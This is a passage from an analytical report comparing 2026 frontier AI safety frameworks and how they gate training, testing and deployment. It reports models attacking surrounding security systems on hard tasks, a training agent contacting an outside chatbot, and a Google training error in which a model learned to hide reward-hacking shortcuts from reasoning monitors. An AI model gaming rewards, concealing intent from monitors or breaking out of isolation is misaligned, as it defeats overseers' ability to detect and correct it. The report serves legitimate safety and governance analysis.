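After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers in settings where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning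 run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government about the delay.

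During the pauses, OpenAI kept training smaller models and ran some Astra work under stricter controls, while many other Astra workloads waited until they met the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases or some work, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic held that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

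#### What the new monitoring costs

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

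OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A reinforcement learning run also uses compute to update the weights, so monitoring would add a smaller percentage to the whole run. If inference took half of the run's compute, for example, monitoring would add about 10%. The actual share of compute used for inference varies a lot between workloads.

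OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the work. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute target by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

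#### The first Critical model

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second test, modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did not try in any.

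These results are encouraging, though OpenAI designed the second test after an incident it already understood. Weeks earlier, new kinds of failure in the long-running model had got past tests based on old ones. As well as relying on alignment, OpenAI planned to release Astra with monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and to give only selected testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

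### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published version 2.

The rule arguably applied from 7 August. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, but it says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Version 2 also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. Some Astra training nevertheless continued during August.

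OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then. On 18 August it described its strictest security level, which applied to all work on Astra, and the rule requires a halt only until such safeguards exist. But the rule refers to a *standard*, and a company that sets the standard for a model it is already training is under pressure to choose one that the model can meet. Written frameworks exist in large part to avoid that pressure.

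On the plainest reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had a Critical standard, but it only slowed development. The wording is loose enough that an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. The rule also explains only part of what OpenAI did, because it applies at Critical, while the two-week pause also covered other models and was largely a response to the July incident. No clause clearly required OpenAI to accept what it called "great cost and delays".

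### Safety documentation before training continues

On 28 September, while its most capable training was paused for the second time, OpenAI argued more generally in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's early guidelines for it cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

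The September position would reverse the burden of proof in version 2, which lets training continue unless there is evidence that a model is, or will become, Critical. Training would instead stop unless someone had written down why it was safe to continue. The rule would cover runs already under way, but not pretraining. It would apply to High models and to models below that level, as long as they were at the frontier.

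The case for requiring documentation of each run is fairly strong after the summer of 2026. A capability threshold is of little use if nobody thinks to assess the dangerous model, and the July model was never a candidate for release. Documenting each run would at least make staff consider what the model could reach and who would notice if it did. METR's template for developers behind the frontier already has a similar rule.

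OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability, and an argument that was sound for one training run may fail for the next. OpenAI therefore treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The phrase "should be required" is also a recommendation, and OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

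### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out an explicit lifecycle, with three stages. Before a model moves from one stage to the next, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

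| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | training, testing and experiments in isolated environments | isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | employees' ordinary work, outside the isolated environments | alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | use by customers | alignment, classifiers, investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

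OpenAI relies most on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model at this stage has not finished its safety training, and it takes many actions that nobody looks at individually. Researchers may also run it at an unusually large scale, and OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways through those layers. Isolation alone had failed in July, so OpenAI also monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

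If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also stop research workloads through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop probably matters more, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

Internal deployment starts when employees get the model for ordinary work, for example in the staff version of ChatGPT. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down any intention to cheat in its reasoning. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Once the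 model is in use, OpenAI monitors especially for confidential data leaving the company.

The review before internal deployment seems to have developed from OpenAI's work on Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that it had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before the model's wider internal use. By November, a review applied to frontier models generally.

For external deployment, OpenAI also runs automated attacks on the model's safeguards, publishes test results and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. Staff review the alerts from internal deployment too, so internal deployment serves as a test for external deployment. After release, staff can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps them catch people who spread a harmful project across many small requests.

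Because the "research" stage combines pretraining, post-training and testing, a model can go from pretraining to testing without passing a review between stages. The documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would fill part of this gap. The three stages also leave out planning and retirement, since they start with training and end with use by customers.

### Policy and practice

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. On 10 November, the latest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included Control Room and a new cybersecurity model, but no new framework. Version 2 is therefore still the current policy, although OpenAI wrote in it that it expected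 to update the framework before any model became Critical. Astra became Critical more than 16 months after version 2 came out.

OpenAI's documents differ in how firmly they bind the company:

- *The Preparedness Framework* is a public commitment that OpenAI made to itself and can rewrite. It can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.
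- *The Frontier Governance Framework* has legal force in California under Senate Bill 53. OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.
- *The posts from July to November* mostly describe what OpenAI does or thinks developers should do. It could change these practices without amending either framework.

The posts contain the strictest rules for training but bind OpenAI least. The document with the clearest legal force has the softest wording on training. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that it uses a combination of methods across pretraining, post-training and product development. The same caution applies to this statement because, like the November post, it describes practice.

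The posts still have some value because they are specific enough for a whistleblower or a journalist to contradict, and OpenAI itself disclosed the September failure. But if OpenAI quietly stopped reviewing models before internal deployment, outsiders could cite only version 2 of the framework, which requires an assessment for some internal agents but not for every model that employees use.

### Coverage of the ten stages

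The levels below are based on the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework and leave out the posts. They depend on whether a model is Critical. If the practices described in November counted as policy, internal deployment would be gated for every frontier model. If OpenAI also adopted its September proposal, post-training would be gated for every frontier model trained with reinforcement learning.

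| Stage | Below Critical | Critical | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | mentioned | mentioned | forecasts can bring safeguards forward, but no planned run needs an assessment |
| Data preparation | mentioned | mentioned | the security programme protects training data from theft and tampering |
| Pretraining | mentioned | gated | OpenAI assesses a checkpoint only if its forecasts justify it; development of a Critical model must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
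| Post-training | mentioned | gated | same rules as for pretraining |
| Testing | assessed | assessed | automated tests before every covered deployment, with deeper tests if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them |
| Internal deployment | gated | gated | below Critical, only for agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| External deployment | gated | gated | no release of a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards |
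| Operation | assessed | assessed | a new assessment if something undermines the case for accepting the risks; a six-monthly check on whether the report needs an update |
| Modification | gated | gated | major changes in access and unexpectedly capable updates count as new deployments |
| Retirement | absent | absent | the definition of systemic risk includes storage, but no duty applies when a model's use ends |

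## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI's halt rule depends on someone forecasting that a model in training will become dangerous. Google DeepMind addresses the same problem with early warnings, which are tests meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, is the latest that Google DeepMind lists. The framework calls for a full assessment as a rule only before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and even then it allows an exception. None of its triggers would clearly have caught a training error that Google disclosed in October 2026.

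### Critical and tracked levels

A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the financial damage in dollars.

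| Area | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | none | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
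| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | none | can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | *acceleration:* has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
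| | | *automation:* can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Google added level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The acceleration level is an odd basis for an early warning, because a model reaches it only after it has already sped up research. Google can monitor this speedup internally, and it allows itself to use evidence about its own rate of progress as well as test scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a frontier model it released that October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work.

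### How much warning the tests give

Early-warning evaluations test a model for the abilities that define each critical level. Google gives the model tools and extra computation so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

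Suppose a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If scores rise by 5 points a month and Google runs full assessments every four months, scores can rise by 20 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 60%. If progress then speeds up to 8 points a month, Google could go from a model that scores 59% to one that scores 91% before the next assessment. It would have to lower the threshold to 48% or test every two and a half months, both of which Version 3.1 allows.

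This calculation requires an interval between assessments, which version 3.1 doesn't set. The next full assessment comes with the next new model or substantially changed version that Google wants to release. A buffer designed for four months is too small if the next release is nine months away. Google can test earlier, but how much warning the threshold gives depends on Google's guess about its own release schedule.

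### From a warning to a launch

The path from a finished training run to a public launch has seven steps, here for an invented model that is good at hacking.

1. *Comparison.* When a post-training run ends, Google compares the result with the last version it fully assessed, looking at things like size, origin and scores on general benchmarks.
2. *Full assessment.* Before the model's first external release, Google runs the early-warning evaluations and considers other evidence, such as tests by outsiders.
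3. *Warning.* The model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Experts from inside Google, and from outside if necessary, work out how close it is to the critical level.
4. *Response plan.* Google decides what to do, which usually means adding safeguards.
5. *Safeguards and safety case.* Staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use and check who its users are. They then try to defeat these safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case. A tracked level requires only the estimate.
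6. *Review.* "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. *Launch.* Google releases the model and monitors how people use it. Material changes to the safety case go back to the reviewers.

The response plan can also be to move the alert threshold, if the risks are acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This makes sense when a test was easier than the real task it represented, but it also lets a company respond to an alert by making later alerts less likely. Version 3.0 suggested adding more tests in this situation, which was safer.

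The framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate disagreements, but it doesn't name the body that reviews the risk or describe its members. Outsiders therefore can't tell how independent Google's reviewers are from the teams that want to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people or groups involved.

For misuse, the reviewers may also consider competitors' models. If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google treats this comparison as an ordinary factor in the estimate, without the conditions that OpenAI attaches to its similar exception.

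### Which decisions depend on which kind of deployment

Version 3.1 distinguishes external deployment from "high-risk" internal deployment, in which employees use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as building Google's security systems or automating AI research. The conditions for deployment depend on the capability level the model has reached.

| Decision | Weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | AI research (critical) | Evading oversight (tracked) |
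|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | adequate security | adequate security | adequate security |
| Ordinary internal deployment | adequate security | adequate security | adequate security |
| High-risk internal deployment | adequate security | adequate security; acceptable remaining risk | adequate security; acceptable remaining risk |
| External deployment | adequate security; acceptable remaining risk | adequate security; acceptable remaining risk | adequate security; acceptable remaining risk |

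Security is therefore the only condition on training. This condition is flexible, because Google can accept security below the recommended level if, for example, it matches the protection of similar models. The framework does not explicitly require pausing a training run whose security falls short, though the condition seems to imply it. METR's December 2025 comparison credited Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development, presumably because of similar wording in version 3.0.

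Google's framework requires no extra safeguards against misuse before employees get a model that could help them plan a cyberattack. Google reasons that background checks and limits on access already deal with misuse by insiders. The table's right-hand columns cover the risks that the model itself will work against the company or speed up research beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

The internal review has a timing problem much like the one in the Code. It applies once a model has reached a level for AI research or evading oversight, but the only fixed time for assessing whether it has is before external release. Google could give a new model to its security engineers in April, assess it in September and find that it should have reviewed the April decision. In practice, Google would probably assume that a successor to a model at the tracked level is also at that level, but the framework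 doesn't require this.

The review also leaves out internal evaluations, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

#### The exception for small releases

Google may skip the full assessment for a "low-risk external deployment", such as a release to a few trusted testers. The reviewers must still find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level, with a safety case if the level is critical. This condition is strict because Google must assume the model has reached such a level instead of testing whether it has. The weak point is the glossary's definition of these releases, which covers only their being small, private and restricted to particular groups, and not what the model can do or which safeguards are on.

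The release of Gemini 4 Argon shows why this could matter. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026, Google gave the model only to a selected group and not to the public. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the group consisted of trusted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The first group would fit the glossary's definition even though it had the less restricted version. There are good reasons to give defenders a head start, and Google may have completed its full assessment before they got access, but the exception would have allowed it to complete the assessment afterwards.

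### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

In version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A training run that ended with 12 times the effective compute of the last tested model would therefore have one test partway through, at six times. The fixed intervals let Google work out how large its safety buffer had to be.

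These intervals were an aim, so they would count only as a mention under this report's coverage levels. Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced them with a looser intention to test the most powerful models regularly. But it also recommended a security level for each critical capability level and required a governance body to approve a safety case before general availability.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new critical level for harmful manipulation as a key change. For the lifecycle, the more important change was that the review now covered external deployment, along with "large scale" internal deployment of models at the critical levels for AI research. Google didn't define "large scale". Version 3.1 replaced it with "high-risk", which is mostly an improvement. Thirty engineers using a model to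 rewrite Google's access controls would be a small but high-risk deployment, while 50,000 employees using it to draft emails would be a large but low-risk one.

Version 3.1 also made the conditions for accepting risk firmer. Version 3.0 introduced them with "for example", which version 3.1 removed. Other changes loosened the timing:

- *Pretraining.* Version 3.0 gave the end of a pretraining run as an example of when to measure a model's abilities. Version 3.1 gives only the end of a post-training run.
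- *Updates.* Under version 3.0, a meaningful new ability or a material gain in performance was enough for a new risk assessment. Under version 3.1, Google must also believe that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
- *Retirement.* Version 3.0 required these reassessments until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 has no end point, which could mean that the duty continues for longer, but it also no longer mentions retirement.

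### The training error behind Gemini 4 Argon's safety report

When AI developers train a model by reinforcement learning, the model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. A coding model might change the tests so that its broken program passes. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and monitoring systems depend on this reasoning because it often reveals the shortcut ("I could just edit the test").

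*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts more than it learned to stop taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

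Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by a quarter.

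In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though it comes from only two small runs.

#### Whether any trigger applied

| Trigger in version 3.1 | Would it have required an assessment of the model? |
|---|---|
| First external release of a new frontier model | no, because the run didn't produce a model for release |
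| End of a post-training run | possibly, but only a comparison of abilities with those of an earlier version |
| Alert threshold for a critical level | no, because hiding shortcuts isn't an ability that these levels measure |
| Tracked level for evading oversight | only if the model had already reached it, and then at no fixed time |
| Monitoring after release | no, because nobody outside Google used the model |
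| Reason to doubt the framework's adequacy | no, because Google would review the framework and not the model |

The tracked level for evading oversight comes closest. A model at that level needs periodic assessments of misalignment risk, which may take into account its tendencies as well as its abilities. But a small experimental model may well be below that level, and finding a training error doesn't trigger an earlier assessment.

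Version 3.0 had an exploratory level that a model would reach if Google could no longer rule out a serious loss of human control even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. This level described the danger better because it covered the possibility that monitoring might fail. But it still concerned what a model was able to hide, so it wouldn't have caught this error in a weak model. Google had no safeguards for the level except further research, and version 3.1 dropped it.

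If the same error had occurred in Argon's main training run, Google would have had a chance to find it before release. Its safety report on Argon has a chapter on alignment that covers cheating and overreach. Dragan and Popa also disclose that Argon tried in rare cases to game its grading during training, though it didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. The framework doesn't clearly require this much, so here too a company's practice went further than its policy.

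### Warnings based on capability

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that it applies at whatever stage of the lifecycle a danger appears. A model might become good at hacking through pretraining, fine-tuning or better tools, and the same test would detect it in each case. A trigger based on compute would miss a small model that had learned from a larger one. Google's framework allows for such cases by letting staff check models that aren't on the frontier.

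Capability thresholds also direct effort to the models that could do serious harm. The model in the accidental run was probably too weak to do much harm, whether or not its reasoning was honest. If Google had to do a full assessment after every faulty experiment, its testers would have less time for models that could help someone attack a hospital. Under version 3.1, Google does look at how a model tends to behave once the model is capable enough.

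The objection is that the way a developer trains a model can create hazards without changing its capability scores. Google's error made the model less transparent, which a capability benchmark would not have detected. The error was not an isolated case, since Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that its own grading had affected a model's written reasoning. Such errors are also easier to prevent than to find later, because the training removes the evidence that would reveal them.

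Training errors can also weaken the warnings. A capability test is informative only if the model performs as well as it can, and Google's report on Argon includes a check for deliberate underperformance on its biological and chemical tests. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the more direct ways to catch this, and is also the example Google gives of an extra safeguard for risky internal deployments. If training has taught a model to leave what it is doing out of its reasoning, a low score is weaker evidence of safety, and the safeguard that should apply after a high score is less reliable.

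Capability thresholds seem like the right way to decide how much protection a model needs, but a poor way to decide when to examine it. Google could keep its capability levels and add a few training events that would trigger a review, such as the discovery that grading had access to the model's reasoning. The written documentation that OpenAI proposed for every frontier training run would serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's periodic reports also reveal such errors, but only some time after they happen.

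### Coverage of the ten stages

The levels depend on whether Google has found that a model has reached a tracked or critical level. As with the Code, a gate counts even if the document doesn't set a date for the decision.

| Stage | Below every level | At a tracked or critical level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | mentioned | mentioned | response plans prepare for future models, but no planned run needs an assessment |
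| Data preparation | mentioned | mentioned | checking training data for tampering is an optional security measure |
| Pretraining | mentioned | gated | Google may test checkpoints "as appropriate"; at a level, further development requires adequate security |
| Post-training | assessed | gated | comparison with the last assessed version when a run ends; same security condition |
| Testing | assessed | assessed | full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some small releases |
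| Internal deployment | mentioned | gated | adequate security for all internal use; a review of the remaining risk only for high-risk use at the levels for AI research and evading oversight |
| External deployment | gated | gated | release depends on a finding that the model is below every level or that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Operation | mentioned | assessed | periodic assessments at the level for evading oversight; at other levels, Google only "may" update its assessment after release |
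| Modification | assessed | gated | Google checks whether a new version needs a full assessment; at a level, it may release the version only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Retirement | absent | absent | version 3.1 no longer mentions it |

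## Models with published weights: Meta's framework and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly assume that the developer keeps a model's weights on its own computers, where it can monitor, change or switch off the model. Some developers publish the weights instead. Meta has done this for years, and its framework has separate rules for doing so. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The company doesn't seem to have a safety framework, but it removed hacking material from the model's training data.

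### What changes once the weights are public

Until publication, an open-weight model goes through the same stages as any other. Afterwards, the last three stages pass to whoever has a copy.

| Stage | The developer hosts the model | Other people run copies |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | the developer sees requests and can block users | whoever runs a copy decides whether to monitor it |
| Modification | the developer can replace the model for everyone at once | old copies stay in use, and anyone with enough computing power can train away the refusals |
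| Retirement | the developer can switch the model off | the model lasts as long as someone keeps a copy |

The developer's safety policy doesn't bind these people. A licence could in principle, but developers have used licences for other purposes. For example, the only condition that Moonshot's licence for its earlier K2 model added to a standard licence was that very large commercial users must display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

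Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for a home computer, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Most people will therefore probably use copies run by hosting companies, which could monitor their customers. A well-funded criminal group could avoid that monitoring by renting hardware and running the model itself.

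### Meta's three stages

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Unlike most developers, Meta set out a process with explicit stages: plan, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. It first works out what a model can probably do and how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It then tests the model and adds safeguards, and finally decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The process covers the lifecycle from planning to release but has no stage for preparing data or retiring a model.

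The 2025 version had three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a model rated critical, not release one rated high, and release one rated moderate or lower. The critical and high ratings depended largely on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta's model helped someone build a weapon but a rival's would have helped just as much, Meta could argue that its own had not uniquely enabled anything. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the "uniquely enable" wording as narrow and unclear, and objected that the framework covered only misuse.

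Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026 and seems to be the latest. It renames the first stage "anticipate", adds loss of control as a risk, and replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard. Meta announced it and a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

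Meta changed its instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". This weakens the rule less than the wording suggests, because Meta may continue development only after it has completed its risk assessments and defined, implemented and validated safeguards. Under OpenAI's halt rule, development can resume earlier, once OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

### Open and closed release in version 2

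Meta now offers closed models as well as open ones, and version 2 distinguishes five kinds of deployment.

| Deployment | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Internal | only Meta's staff |
| Limited | a few vetted outsiders |
| Controlled | a small percentage of product users, before a wider release |
| Closed release | users of Meta's products, without the weights |
| Open release | anyone who downloads the weights |

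Meta decides how hard to test a model based on how it plans to deploy it. It tests the base model's hacking ability before internal use, and gives the model tools for the tests before a release in its products. If Meta plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it also trains the model to be better at dangerous tasks, to estimate what a determined person could do with a downloaded copy.

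The first round of hacking tests uses simple challenges, and Meta gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta rates it provisionally high and cannot go ahead with the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. One success in ten attempts is enough to solve a challenge, so a model can reach 75% while failing most of its attempts. A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Someone with their own copy of the model can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.

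Suppose a model reaches 60% in its best category with tools, and 80% after fine-tuning on hacking tasks. Meta could offer the model in a closed release without further hacking tests, but could not publish the weights yet. In effect, the framework makes publishing the weights a separate checkpoint, although it never describes it that way.

Part of the definition of the critical level also depends on the release plan. A model counts as critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If filters on Meta's servers would work but no safeguard would work once the weights were published, the same model could be critical for an open release and only high for a closed one. Meta could then reduce the risk by keeping the model closed, which seems sensible.

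The rules are less clear for a model that Meta first offers in closed form and whose weights it publishes later. Open release is a kind of deployment, so the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk should have to approve it. But the framework mentions this case only as a reason to update the model's published safety report "promptly", which might allow the update to come after the weights are published.

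For open models, the weakest part of Meta's framework is its standard for biological and chemical risks. As an example, Meta says a model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests on one test, and 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Refusal rates are useful for a hosted model, but they provide little reassurance about weights that someone can retrain. Meta says it will consider attackers who retrain a model. If it applied that strictly, few models above the moderate level could pass on refusals alone.

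The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Meta's safety framework a C−, just below Google DeepMind's C. The institute also found that the large developers' updated frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Version 2 of Meta's framework has some thresholds and names the decision-makers, so the criticism about independent audits fits it best.

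### What Moonshot removed from the training data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot AI announced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on 23 October 2026 and attributed its gains to much more reinforcement learning. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew along with its other abilities. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general data for mid-training (a phase between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

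It then tested the effect by giving the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores for K3 and DeepSeek's model. The drop from 90.5% to 81% is between two versions of K3.1 Pro, both far better at hacking than K3. Without the removal, the further training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%.

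For an open-weight model, removing training data has an advantage over refusals and filters, because someone who downloads the model can train away its refusals fairly easily but needs suitable data and more training to restore missing skills. The disadvantage is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that understands how the Linux kernel manages memory already has much of the knowledge it needs to attack it. Removal might work better for knowledge with fewer everyday uses, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, but Moonshot's test doesn't cover such knowledge.

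The removal also shows that data preparation continues after pretraining has begun. Moonshot chose new data for each later phase and could use what it had learned about the model's growing abilities. But it couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned, so a developer that wants to rely on this safeguard has to apply it from the first base model.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), did the opposite with GLM-5.3. It deliberately added data and exercises that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This made the model better at exploiting flaws than Z.ai had intended, and the company delayed publishing the weights because of the risk.

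Moonshot has apparently not published a safety framework, and it isn't among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. The closest thing is a principle, stated in its announcement, that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. This principle covers only one risk, and Moonshot did not commit to applying it to its next model or say who would decide whether a model met it.

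### Twelve days between hosting and publication

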